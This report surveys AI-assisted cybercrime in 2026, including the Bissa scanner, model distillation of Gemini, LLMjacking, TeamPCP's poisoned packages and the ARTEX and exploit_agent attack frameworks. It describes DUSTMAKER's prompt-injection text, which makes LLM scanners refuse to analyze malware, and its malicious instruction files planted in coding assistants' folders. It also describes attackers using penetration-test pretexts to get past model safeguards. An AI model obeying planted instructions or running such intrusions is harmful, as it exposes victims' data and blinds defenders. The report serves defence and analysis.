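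The system later appeared as a production dashboard, a control page in real use rather than in testing. It could organise and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. Validating a secret means checking that it still works, usually by trying it. Many stolen keys no longer work because their owners have replaced them, so the dashboard helps a thief find a working key for a large cloud account without trying thousands by hand.

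CyberInsider doesn't report how many of the 23,800 secrets worked, how many people or companies they belonged to, or how long it took to collect them. The total is larger than the "thousands" in the six-hour case, but it could have built up over several months. The operator may also have bought some of the secrets, since criminals trade them.

Recon and the six-hour campaign share some features, including Markdown instructions and attempts to find credentials. These are weak evidence of a link, because Markdown is the usual format for instructing agents and credentials are among the most common things to steal. One person could be behind both, but nothing published shows it.

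Mitchell quotes GTIG as saying that an operation marked "a transition from passive, endpoint-focused infostealers to offensive agentic harvesting". An infostealer is malware that copies the passwords saved on an infected computer. Agentic harvesting uses agents to search other people's systems for secrets. Mitchell doesn't identify the operation, and the description could fit either Recon or the six-hour campaign, so it is hard to assess GTIG's claim that the change was "a critical evolution".

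### The Bissa scanner

*Bissa Scanner Exposed*, an independent investigation from April, shows in much more detail how one criminal used such tools. It comes from The DFIR Report, which analyses real break-ins, and describes another server that its operator had left open. The server contained more than 13,000 files, including transcripts of the operator's sessions with Claude Code. The operator used both Claude Code and OpenClaw in their daily work, and OpenClaw's logs show that it was set to use Claude Sonnet 4.6.

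The Bissa scanner is a program that breaks into websites in bulk. It downloaded lists of targets and tried to exploit React2Shell, a publicly known flaw in software that many websites use. If the attack worked, it searched the server for .env files, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets. It then scored the result and alerted the operator.

The DFIR Report found that the scanner had tried millions of targets and had more than 900 confirmed successes. If "millions" means at least two million, the scanner succeeded about once per 2,000 targets, or less often. No human hacker could work through that many failures by hand, so this kind of crime depended on automation long before language models.

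The scanner's operator used Claude Code mainly to work on the scanner, and the requests were ones that any programmer taking over a large program might make. The transcripts show the operator asking it to read the scanner's code, explain how the program handed out targets, find out why it had missed some and review test results. Claude Code also documented the project well enough for the operator to rebuild parts of it.

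The operator decided what to do with the results. Each alert arrived in a private Telegram chat as a single line summarising who the victim was, how much access the scanner had gained and what secrets were there. The DFIR Report tied the operation to a single operator because the chat had only two members, a bot and one human. That is good evidence that one person read the alerts, though others may have helped without leaving a trace in the chat.

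The operator then concentrated on the most valuable victims, especially in finance, cryptocurrency and retail. One was a tax and financial advice firm. The server held bank details, tax records and Social Security numbers of that firm's clients, along with direct evidence that the scanner had broken into the firm's systems. The server also held business records from a payments company and a payroll platform, but The DFIR Report could not establish how the operator had got into those two.

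Such totals can easily overstate the number of victims. The operator's online archive contained more than 65,000 files from 10 to 21 April, but the scanner had uploaded many of them repeatedly, and there were only about 30,000 different file names. The number of victims could be lower still, because one company can have many settings files. Recon's 23,800 secrets may also include duplicates or several secrets from the same company, so that figure is best read as the size of a collection.

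Bissa also shows why Recon's file names are not enough to judge its autonomy. The contents of Bissa's folders show that the operation involved an automated scanner, an AI assistant that helped improve it, and a person who chose which victims to pursue. Someone who saw only a list of the folders, including those for Claude Code transcripts and OpenClaw logs, might conclude that agents had run the whole operation.

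### How much human work was left

SiliconANGLE reports that, according to GTIG, the main change since May was how little humans were still involved. The six-hour campaign supports this more for some steps than for others, as a comparison with Bissa shows.

| Step | Six-hour campaign | Bissa scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a base for the attack | The attacker broke into a cloud system | The operator used a separate server |
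| Building the tool | A chatbot planned and built it from a prompt and playbooks | The operator developed it with help from Claude Code |
| Scanning and collecting | Agents managed the scan | An automated scanner did both |
| Fixing errors | Agents did it during the attack | The operator worked on them with Claude Code |
| Choosing which victims to pursue | Not public | The operator chose from the alerts |

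Bissa's operator had already automated the scanning and collecting, so the clearest difference is who handled errors. That operator had to notice that the scanner was missing targets and tell Claude Code. In the six-hour campaign, the agents handled problems as they came up, and the attacker could in principle have done something else in the meantime.

It is less clear that human involvement was falling among criminals in general. In the May report's main criminal case, people used AI to write an exploit, which is a different job from running a scan, so comparing the two cases doesn't show that anyone had handed over work they used to do themselves. A better measure would be how often the attacker stepped in during the six hours, but the press accounts give no number. Their descriptions range from "little manual input" in Mitchell's article to SiliconANGLE's statement that troubleshooting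 ran "without an operator".

Google described agents in general as more autonomous than those in its main example. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off* quotes GTIG on systems that make "dynamic decisions without the need for human oversight". In February, Google had defined agentic AI as working without "constant" oversight. That earlier wording fits the six-hour campaign better, because a person broke into the cloud system, set the goal and supplied the instructions. eSecurity Planet similarly describes agents that coordinate parts of an attack "under human direction".

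### Known techniques and no autonomous zero-days

According to CyberInsider, GTIG's researchers said the campaign was significant for how quickly and independently the agents combined existing techniques, not for any new technique. Later research outside Google is consistent with this. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to break into several kinds of systems. The agents relied on standard tools and left distinctive traces. Dekel and Fakterman work for Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which competes with Google in selling security products, so their agreement with Google on this point is useful evidence.

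GTIG also qualified its findings by saying it had not seen full autonomy. SiliconANGLE and eSecurity Planet apply this statement to whole attacks, while CyberInsider applies it only to finding and exploiting zero-days. The six-hour campaign is consistent with both versions, because a person made the first break-in. The automated attack that Otto reported in November made the broad version out of date but doesn't contradict the narrow one, because, according to Markovic, the framework exploited flaws for which fixes already existed.

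A thief who wants credentials seldom needs a zero-day. Bissa's operator got into more than 900 organisations with a publicly known flaw. Many organisations are slow to install fixes, and an attacker who scans millions of systems only has to find the few that are late. An agent that could discover new flaws would be more dangerous to organisations that keep their software up to date, but many others are already exposed to known ones.

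Hultquist made a similar point in a statement to The Hacker News, quoted in *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). He said GTIG was as concerned as everyone else about AI and software flaws, but hackers were also applying AI in several other areas. He expected agents to create "a scaled, faster adversary", and criminals to prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to". The six-hour campaign is a good example of such an attack, but it is only one case, and his claim about criminals' preferences is a forecast.

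Hultquist also said that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". This is a sensible working assumption for defenders, who gain little by assuming an attacker has no access to a chatbot. It isn't a finding, since GTIG cannot observe every hacker. "In some capacity" also covers everything from translating an email to running a group of agents, so the statement doesn't show how common campaigns like this one are.

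Because the agents used known techniques, known defences still work against them. The DFIR Report recommends installing fixes promptly and moving important credentials out of .env files into a dedicated system that supplies them to programs when needed. It also recommends credentials that expire quickly. A key that is valid for only an hour is useless to a thief who collects it at noon and sorts through the results that evening. Agents that test and use keys immediately would reduce this protection, but they would still have to work within the hour.

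It also recommends planting fake keys that alert the owner as soon as anyone tries them. These should work well against a system like Recon, which can test the secrets it collects. A program that automatically checks 23,800 keys is likely to try the fake ones too, while a careful human thief might recognise a suspicious key and leave it alone.

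## Theft of AI accounts, models and computing power

The stolen secrets on the Recon server included keys to AI services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. A thief with such a key can use a model at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. During 2026, Google described a growing variety of attacks aimed at stealing AI, as well as hackers who got their AI in ways that made them harder for AI companies to detect.

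### Copying a model by questioning it

The first case in the February report is model extraction, also called distillation, in which someone asks an existing model a large number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. This involves no break-in, and the new model's developer never gets the original's files, so the result is an imitation rather than an exact copy. But it can be much faster and cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

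In one campaign, people sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract its reasoning, the intermediate steps it works through before answering. Google typically shows users only a summary of these steps. The senders told Gemini to keep the language of its "thinking content" consistent with the user's language, which could pass for a reasonable request from someone who doesn't read English. The questions covered so many kinds of task that Google suspected an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in other languages. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning, but did not say how many useful answers the senders had already collected.

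Google did not identify who ran this campaign. It attributed the extraction attempts it had seen to private companies and researchers around the world, and said that no state-backed group it tracked had directly attacked a leading model in 2025. Google calls extraction a form of intellectual property theft, but it also offers distillation to its own cloud customers. The people it accuses had legitimate access to Gemini and used it in ways that broke Google's terms of service. Because Google is the injured party, its commercial interests may partly explain why distillation is so prominent in a report about hackers.

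Someone could also create a security risk by copying a coding model's abilities into a model without safeguards. Google mentioned this risk in February but published no example. The Hacker News reports that by September people were also trying to extract Gemini's ability to understand images and sound and to generate images and video.

### Criminal AI that ran on commercial models

Criminals who wanted an AI without safeguards had trouble making their own. In February Google described Xanthorox, a toolkit that its seller advertised as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" for writing malware and phishing campaigns. GTIG found that the seller had combined several open-source programs, including Hexstrike, and connected them to commercial AI products such as Gemini.

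Buyers who expected privacy were misled. A model on the seller's own machines would have kept their prompts away from AI companies, but Xanthorox used Google's service. Google disabled all the accounts and projects it had linked to the toolkit and cited the case as an example of criminals struggling to develop their own models. One dishonest advertisement is limited evidence of that, although Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) also follows criminal forums.

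A service like Xanthorox needs API keys, which creates a market for stolen ones. Google found that attackers regularly took keys from One API and New API, open-source platforms for using AI models. The attackers got in through publicly known weaknesses, such as unchanged default passwords. The platforms are popular in countries with internet censorship, so some buyers of resold access may be people who can't get their own accounts, rather than hackers.

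The trade was already organised by the February report. Techzine's *First large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, in which criminals searched for exposed AI systems, checked that they worked and sold access to them. Decoy systems set up by researchers recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. Because the targets were decoys, these figures measure attempts rather than successful thefts.

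### Accounts in bulk

By May, Google was describing groups that obtained accounts in large numbers. UNC6201 tried to use a registration script that, according to Google, was supposed to handle the whole sign-up process, including the tests meant to keep out automated users. Google described only attempted use, so the script may not have worked. UNC5673 ran pooling software. Both tools make account bans less effective, save money and hide what a group is doing.

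UNC5673 mainly targets governments in South and Southeast Asia. Pooling accounts could help it avoid notice because each account shows only part of its work. For example, an AI company might notice 3,000 questions about one ministry from a single account. If 60 accounts spread across three companies sent 50 questions each, each company would see only some of them, and no account would stand out.

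Google recommended that AI companies look for network traces of software that pools accounts. These traces can link several accounts, but they don't show that the user is a spy, since the software is public and people also use it to share costs.

### From a poisoned package to a ransom demand

A separate part of the May report covered attacks on AI systems. Google said that leading models had remained highly resilient and that attackers were targeting the software around them. In February, for example, GTIG saw malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, the AI assistant later found on the Recon server. OpenClaw has extensive access to its user's computer, so a malicious add-on can copy files or install other programs. VirusTotal now scans every add-on in OpenClaw's public marketplace.

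The most serious case involved TeamPCP, a criminal group that GTIG tracks as UNC6780. In late March the group claimed responsibility for compromising several popular software projects, including Trivy, which scans for security flaws, and LiteLLM, a gateway to many AI models. Such attacks spread because programmers build on packages, which are ready-made code that other people publish, and usually trust the updates. An attacker who adds malicious code to one package can reach everyone who installs the new version.

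LiteLLM was an especially useful package for attackers to poison. A company that uses Gemini, Claude and GPT can send all its requests through LiteLLM instead of connecting to each model separately. LiteLLM needs a key for every model, so an attacker who gets into it may find all the keys in one place.

According to Google, TeamPCP got into software projects through poisoned packages on PyPI, the main download site for Python code, and through malicious pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. It then planted SANDCLOCK, a credential-stealing program, in those projects. SANDCLOCK ran on companies' build systems, which automatically assemble and test new software. It stole the keys these systems use to fetch private code and publish the finished product, including keys for Amazon's cloud and GitHub.

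TeamPCP used some of the stolen credentials to plant malware in more software. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg's description of this cycle, in which malware in one programming tool reaches the developers of other tools, and the group uses those developers' credentials to publish malicious versions of their tools too.

Google said TeamPCP made money from other stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment, and with groups that threaten to publish stolen data. *TeamPCP shows why package cleanup is not containment* (Wes, 2026), a post on the security blog AlphaHunt, names the ransomware group Vect as a partner. TeamPCP harvested the credentials and Vect tried them against victims, with at least one verified use of Vect's ransomware. Removing the poisoned package doesn't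 end such an attack, because the criminals still have the credentials.

*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, a series of updates from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, shows how the group alternated between theft and sale. On 28 March, SANS reported that new compromises had stopped and the group was turning to making money. Over the next 11 days, SANS headlines covered the release of data from AstraZeneca, a breach of the European Commission's cloud systems and the theft of source code from Cisco. After a pause of 26 days, attackers compromised three more projects at once, including xinference, a package for running AI models. The pause suggests that exploiting the credentials took longer than stealing them.

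None of these steps requires a language model, and Google called the methods traditional. The campaign is good evidence that AI software had become worth attacking, but it doesn't show that AI had made the attackers more capable.

Estimates of the damage vary. Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, reports early fears that the LiteLLM attack alone might have affected tens of thousands of corporate systems. In August, Australian investigators said the whole campaign had affected more than 1,000 organisations and exposed more than 500,000 credentials. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, Mandiant had already estimated by 3 April, before the later attacks, that more than 1,000 online software environments were affected. An environment isn't the same as an organisation, and both counts of "more than 1,000" are best read as minimums.

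### DUSTMAKER and the AI coding assistant

In April TeamPCP began using a new program, DUSTMAKER. GTIG told The Hacker News that it was the successor to SANDCLOCK, which TeamPCP had used in March and April. SANDCLOCK was written mainly for Linux and also targeted cryptocurrency wallets. DUSTMAKER runs on several operating systems, works best on systems that build and publish software, and mainly targets credentials that can be used for extortion.

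DUSTMAKER steals tokens from the memory of GitHub's build machines while they run. TeamPCP can use these tokens to publish a poisoned version of a package that appears to come from the real developers and passes the automatic trust checks in AI coding tools, Infosecurity Magazine reports. A developer who lets an AI assistant choose packages may therefore get no warning.

DUSTMAKER also puts malicious files in the hidden folders where AI coding assistants keep their settings and instructions for a project. Programmers seldom open these folders, and the assistants change the contents so often that one more file is easy to miss. The assistants already have access to the system and follow the instructions they read in these folders, so DUSTMAKER can use them to run malicious scripts.

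DUSTMAKER's other new trick targets security scanners that ask a language model whether a suspicious file is dangerous. DUSTMAKER contains text meant to make the model refuse to analyze the file, so that the scanner fails to report what the code does. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone hides text in a document to change how a model behaves. Scanners should be able to counter it fairly easily by treating a refusal as suspicious and passing the file to a person or a conventional scanner.

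GTIG said that neither the poisoned assistant folders nor the prompt injection had appeared in SANDCLOCK. TeamPCP had therefore adapted to developers' use of AI within weeks of the LiteLLM attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that TeamPCP also collected credentials for AI tools and sold them to other criminal groups.

### Charges in Australia and the months since

On 26 August Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, over alleged membership of TeamPCP. Martin reports that the police called them "principal participants" and did not rule out more arrests. Google's September report mainly covers earlier months, so it can't show whether the charges weakened the group.

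No new attacks appear to have been clearly attributed to TeamPCP since September, and there appears to be no significant news from the court case. But similar attacks have continued. In October, attackers stole GitHub tokens using a leaked LiteLLM master key that nobody had cancelled, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). They then published a malicious package on PyPI that stole credentials and installed a backdoor, a hidden way back into the victim's computer.

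The resemblance to TeamPCP's methods is not enough to identify the attackers. Krebs notes that in May somebody published the source code of the third version of Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that TeamPCP had used. GTIG expected others to imitate the group because of its publicity, its apparent success and the release of its malware. This kind of attack may therefore continue even if some of the people behind it are arrested.

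### Models and research held to ransom

The September report also describes several cases between April and June in which criminals stole AI models, prompts, source code and research, then threatened to publish everything unless the owner paid. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the victims were technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies in North America and Europe, but it doesn't name them or give the ransom sums.

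Stealing a model's files is a more complete theft than distillation, because anyone who has the files can run an exact copy. Suppose a pharmaceutical company spends two years training a model to predict which molecules are worth testing. If a criminal publishes the files, competitors get the result of that work for free, and the company can't change its model the way it would change a password. Stolen prompts and instructions are less valuable but can still reveal how a company works.

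Criminals have long threatened to publish stolen company data, so these cases don't necessarily show a new kind of criminal. Companies now keep more of their valuable work in AI systems, so a thief who copies everything on a server will get more of that work.

### Computing power on the victim's bill

In another case from the September report, an attacker used a leaked token for GitHub, a code-sharing site, to rent computing power at the victim's expense. Such a token can give access to a company's private code, which often contains keys to its cloud account. Someone who finds a key may be able to start new servers that the provider bills to the company.

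Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMjacking* (2026), published with Mandiant on 2 November, describes a closely related theft. In LLMjacking (from "large language model" and "hijacking"), a thief uses a victim's access to AI models. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access. At $100,000 a day, a bill reaches $1 million in ten days, so a company that checks its cloud costs only once a month may notice far too late.

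Most thieves got in with stolen or exposed tokens, including GitHub tokens. One group, UNC6993, entered a cloud system with a badly configured key and used it to reach a model. It also set up a page that invited people to join a group of AI users, then tricked them into pasting in data from their logged-in sessions. The data contained a token that let UNC6993 use their accounts without a password or a second proof of identity. In minor cases, people persuade a company's customer service chatbot to write code for them.

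Stealing computing power is much older than language models. *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Oligo linked TeamPCP to servers used since 2020 for cryptojacking, the secret use of other people's computers to produce cryptocurrency. Cryptojacking usually runs up costs gradually, but Google found that LLMjacking can run up a large bill within hours.

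Such bills are a poor measure of how much hacking people do with AI. A thief may resell the access to someone who wants to write essays or generate pictures, and the victim's bill would be just as high. Distinguishing these uses from hacking would require seeing the prompts.

### A private model in somebody else's cloud

GTIG suspects UNC6508, a China-linked group, of running an open-weight model in its victims' clouds. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that this gave the hackers free computing power and made detection depend more on the victims' own security controls.

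UNC6508 was well placed to do this. Google had earlier traced the group's attacks on North American research organisations back to 2023. The group often broke in through REDCap, software for managing medical and scientific studies. In one case, it installed malware that collected passwords and survived software upgrades. Some of these intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year. Ticong points out that research organisations already use a lot of computing power, which makes an unauthorised model easier to overlook.

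The group was also looking for AI research in academic, medical and military institutions, Infosecurity Magazine reports. It is unclear which model the group ran or why. One obvious use would be to sort through stolen documents on the spot and copy only the interesting ones, which would attract less attention than copying everything. In May Google had warned that hackers could use a victim's own AI systems this way, but neither the warning nor the later case shows that UNC6508 did so.

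### Who still sees the prompts

These ways of getting AI leave different evidence, and Google is not always the one that has it.

| How the attacker gets AI | Who receives the prompts | What could expose the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| An account on Gemini | Google | Technical traces that link the account to a known group |
| A pool of accounts | Several companies, each of which gets a part | Traces of the pooling software |
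| A service such as Xanthorox | The companies whose models it uses | The accounts behind the service |
| A stolen key | The company that runs the model, under the victim's name | A sudden rise in the victim's bill |
| An open-weight model in a victim's cloud | No AI company | Unexplained computing, or files left on the victim's servers |

An attacker who uses a stolen Gemini key is still partly visible to Google, because the prompts go to Gemini. But they come from a legitimate customer's account, such as a retailer's, so Google has to work out that someone else is sending them.

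Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this record-keeping used to hold attackers back. AI companies log what people do with their models, so a hacker who used one risked revealing methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 removed that risk because it was the first open-weight model that many people considered capable of long, multi-step tasks.

The privacy argument is convincing, because hackers can reveal secrets to an AI provider, as the Iranian group did when it gave Gemini its server's address and encryption key. It is less certain that fear of logs held many hackers back. Google's reports describe state-backed groups that kept using Gemini for months, and the China-linked group with the unfinished framework was still using it during the period the September report covers. Running a capable open-weight model also takes expensive hardware, which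 not every hacker has. Stolen computing power removes that obstacle, so the two trends are likely to reinforce each other.

As more hackers take these routes, Google's record of Gemini prompts covers less of their activity, which makes it harder to estimate how fast they are adopting AI. The published UNC6508 case is too small to show how often hackers take these routes, and GTIG only suspects that the group was involved.

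More of the evidence will have to come from the victims. Investigators who reach a cloud system in time may find the model's files, the prompts and the stolen data on the same servers. They would learn more from these than Google could from the prompts alone.

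## November: agent frameworks in live intrusions

The main case in the 16 November report comes from another server that its operator had left open to the internet. The server held exploit_agent, GTIG's name for an AI system that reads software updates, works out which flaw each one fixes and attacks websites that have not installed the update. The report also covers hackers who use ready-made agent frameworks, which are programs that run one or more agents, connect them to tools and store what they find. The best documented of these frameworks is ARTEX, which Mandiant and GTIG had described in a separate paper published on 30 October.

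### Attacks built from software updates

Suppose some online shop software shows an order to anyone who enters its number. The developer adds a line that checks whether the order belongs to the logged-in customer, and publishes the update. Someone who compares the old and new code sees the added check and can infer that the old version lets customers read each other's orders. They can then write a program that collects orders from every shop still running that version.

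Hackers have long worked backward from software fixes to find and exploit flaws, but this takes skill and patience. According to Otto, exploit_agent continuously compares versions of widely used software, using several agents and a mix of leading commercial models and models running on private machines. When a fix appears, it infers the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) reports that it attacks without waiting for approval.

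The time saved can give attackers longer to exploit websites that haven't been updated. Suppose a website's owner installs an update four days after its release. An attacker who needs three days to turn that update into a working attack has one day to use it, but one whose agent does the work in an hour has almost the full four days. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that such attacks could leave organisations less time to respond, because a patch is public at once but "only protects you once you've installed it".

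Because exploit_agent needs a fix to compare, it can't find zero-days, which have no fix yet. When Google writes that hackers automated "vulnerability discovery", it therefore seems to mean working out flaws that others had already found and fixed. An organisation that installs updates immediately is largely safe from such attacks.

Some coverage blurs this difference. Otto cites the 22 zero-days that hackers exploited in August as evidence of attackers' speed. *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) puts the same rise in exploited zero-days under a heading about the growing number of AI cyberattacks. Neither article shows that AI found any of those zero-days.

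Kelli Vanderlee, a GTIG analyst and one of the report's four authors, told Information Age that this was the first case Google had identified in which hackers used language models to automate finding a flaw, writing the exploit and breaking in. The criminals in the May report knew of a flaw that the software's maker didn't, but Google published no evidence that AI had launched an attack with it. The November case involved easier flaws and much more automation.

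### Whether exploit_agent broke into anything

Google says hackers used the system in real attacks. Otto quotes the company as reporting that they had automated both finding and exploiting flaws, with no "human in the loop". Vanderlee said the aim was unauthorised access to organisations. Arghire (2026) also described the attacks as real in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*.

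The server held stolen data that pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. But it also held other tools, including scripts for guessing passwords, exploring a victim's network and installing webshells, which are small programs that let a hacker send commands to the web server they run on. Some of the stolen data may therefore have come from guessed passwords or from attacks that a person ran by hand.

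One script deleted webshells that rival hackers had installed. Its author evidently expected to find other intruders on the same sites, which suggests that many of the targets were poorly protected.

*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the hackers had successfully attacked with exploit_agent. The press accounts don't name the flaws either. The case is good evidence that somebody used an automated system against real websites, but it gives little indication of how often the system succeeded.

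Other evidence suggests that AI-written exploits often fail. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Google did not link them to exploit_agent. Defenders still have to spend time checking whether each supposed exploit is a threat.

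Google also highlighted an August campaign against customers of PaperCut, an Australian company that makes printer management software. Information Age reported that the hackers used language models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets, and that they attacked hundreds of organisations. That is many more than the published number for exploit_agent, but Information Age did not make clear how much of the campaign was directed by people.

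### What ARTEX is and how it divides the work

ARTEX is a penetration testing framework, like Hexstrike and Strix. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in July 2026 and said it was for authorised security tests. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains how it works. The operator supplies a target and an objective, and an agent called the planner breaks the objective into tasks. Worker agents carry out the tasks with ordinary security tools. The framework records their findings and progress in a graph that all the agents share.

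Suppose a tester names a hotel chain and asks ARTEX to try to access its booking records. The planner might have one worker list the chain's websites and others examine them. One worker finds an old portal for travel agents and adds it to the graph. The planner reads the new entry and assigns a worker to test the portal's login page. If that worker can't get in, the planner can switch to the server behind the chain's mobile app without further instructions from the tester.

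The suspected Chinese group in the May report had combined Hexstrike with a separate memory system to track its findings. ARTEX includes the planner, workers and memory in one package. It does not include a command-and-control system for managing computers after a break-in, so users have to add their own. Cisco Talos found several such systems running on the same servers as ARTEX, along with GoPhish, a tool for sending test phishing emails.

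ARTEX has no language model of its own either. It can use Claude and GPT, but most attackers connect it to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a notice to organisations dated 13 November. The FBI attributes this to the models' abilities, their fairly low price and their lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the work as a penetration test. APT31 used a similar pretext with Gemini in 2025. Google can close a Gemini account when it detects such a pretext, but it has no control over DeepSeek accounts.

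Autumn-27 made the GitHub page unavailable on 8 October after reports of abuse. This had little effect on supply because other people had already published copies and modified versions, and a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO, also exists. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages open to the internet. The FBI thinks the true number of installations is probably much higher, because many would be behind firewalls or on private networks.

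Security testers and curious programmers also install such tools, and one person can run several copies, so these 1,600 pages don't represent 1,600 hackers. Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable installations of PentAGI, another framework that attackers have used, and the same limits apply to that count.

### What investigators saw ARTEX do

Hackers have used ARTEX in attacks since at least August, about a month after its release. The FBI lists victims in ten sectors, including finance, government, defence, energy and healthcare. Cisco Talos says the users are mostly financially motivated criminals and China-linked hackers.

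In South Korea, criminals used ARTEX against financial institutions and stole personal information on about 67,000 people. Another attack, which affected customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 tenants, the separate areas that a cloud service keeps for different customers. The attackers may have taken data from only some of these tenants, or from none.

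The FBI also says that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access, roughly an administrator's level of control, in under three hours. There is no published average, and slower or failed attempts may be common. The FBI cites other publications for this figure and for those from South Korea and ConnectWise, so its notice is partly a summary of earlier research.

The largest known campaign began on 17 October, nine days after Autumn-27 withdrew the original. In *ARTEX at Scale*, Trent (2026) summarises a report on it by the security company CrowdStrike. Over 11 days, a China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Trent does not say that all of them were breached.

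A person directed the agents, which shared their findings and switched routes when blocked. In one intrusion, the planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words). Text is counted again each time a model rereads it, and the planner probably had to reread its notes many times as new findings came in.

Even reading this much can be affordable. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, 1.4 billion tokens would cost $1,400. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) reports AI costs of up to $1,500 for some campaigns. That sum excludes the operator's time, servers and other tools, but a criminal with stolen bank records could easily recover it.

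Matthews reports that, besides ARTEX, Google saw a framework called CAIRN in attacks whose targets included the American aerospace sector, and a tool based on PentAGI that scanned organisations across Asia for weaknesses. Scanning is only the beginning of an attack, and no victim count has been published for either case. Otto also mentions a China-linked group building its own automated framework, probably for espionage. This may be the group with the unfinished framework from the September report.

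### What slowed the agents down

According to the FBI, ARTEX sends large amounts of unusual traffic that can trigger alerts, but it works so quickly that defenders have little time to respond. If an alert arrives at 2 a.m. and the intruder needs three hours to gain administrator access, an analyst who reads the alert at 9 a.m. is too late to prevent it. Some systems therefore have to respond automatically, for example by disconnecting a computer or suspending an account until someone can investigate.

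Security software on individual computers also helped. In one case the FBI describes, it blocked ARTEX's several attempts to reach the domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts across a Windows network. But the agents also listed Windows machines without CrowdStrike's protection. Trent similarly reports that VAPOR PANDA's agents deliberately avoided protected machines.

If a company has security software on 950 of its 1,000 computers, a hacker working by hand might run into one of the 950 and set off an alarm, but an agent can methodically identify the other 50 and use only those. CrowdStrike has a commercial reason to report that hackers avoid its product, but the practical advice is sound whichever company's software an organisation uses.

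Agents are also good at finding forgotten systems. The FBI warns about supplier portals, employee applications and old services, which usually get less attention than a company's main website. A human attacker with a week to work would probably try the most promising systems first. ARTEX can check the rest as well, so organisations need a complete list of their internet-connected systems, including those their partners can use to get in.

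Cisco Talos predicts that the frameworks will probably be able to move through a network by themselves, pick out valuable data and steal it. It also predicts that future attacks will very likely end with an agent starting ransomware. The FBI's account suggests that autonomous movement between machines had already begun, since ARTEX attempted it even where the defences stopped it.

### What Stage 5 means

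In Google's announcement, GTIG's analysts also said the threat had reached Stage 5, according to *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* (Mancini, 2026), an article for The Hill. At this stage, AI models have carried out "multiple attack lifecycle stages" with at least one human operator involved.

In that definition, the lifecycle stages are the steps of a single attack, such as researching a target, getting in and stealing data, whereas Stage 5 is a rating of how far attackers in general have come.

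Mancini does not define Stages 1 to 4 or say how many stages there are, who devised the scale, or what evidence changed the rating. Otto and Matthews do not mention the scale. "Stage 5" therefore means little by itself, because it could be the top of a five-stage scale or the middle of a ten-stage one.

Mancini's definition of Stage 5 is more useful than the number. It fits ARTEX well, since a person chooses the target and the objective and agents do much of the rest. But it also seems to fit September's six-hour campaign, in which a person broke into a cloud system and agents then scanned for other victims and collected their credentials. If the definition is complete, attackers had already reached Stage 5 by June. Google may have waited for more cases before raising its rating, or the full definition may include a condition that the article leaves out.

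exploit_agent is harder to place, because Google says it attacked with no human in the loop. One explanation is that the "loop" runs only from a published fix to a break-in, and that the human operator is the person who installed the system and supplied its API keys. Another is that the rating describes the threat as a whole, so one more advanced case would not be enough to raise it. Both are guesses, but under either one Google's two statements are compatible.

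### How autonomous the attacks were

"The era of autonomous attacks has arrived", Google declared in its announcement. The two best documented cases support this to different degrees.

| Part of the attack | VAPOR PANDA with ARTEX | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | The operator | Not public, though the stolen data points to French websites |
| Finding a weakness | Agents | Agents, from published fixes |
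| Launching the attack | Agents, under the operator's direction | Agents, without approval |
| Exploring the victim's network | Agents, at least in part | Scripts on the server; who started them is not public |

"Autonomous" accurately describes how exploit_agent went from finding a weakness to attacking it. Otto goes further, describing an attack with no human "at any stage of the intrusion", but the sentence he quotes from Google covers only discovery and exploitation. The published details don't show that AI also explored the networks or chose what to steal.

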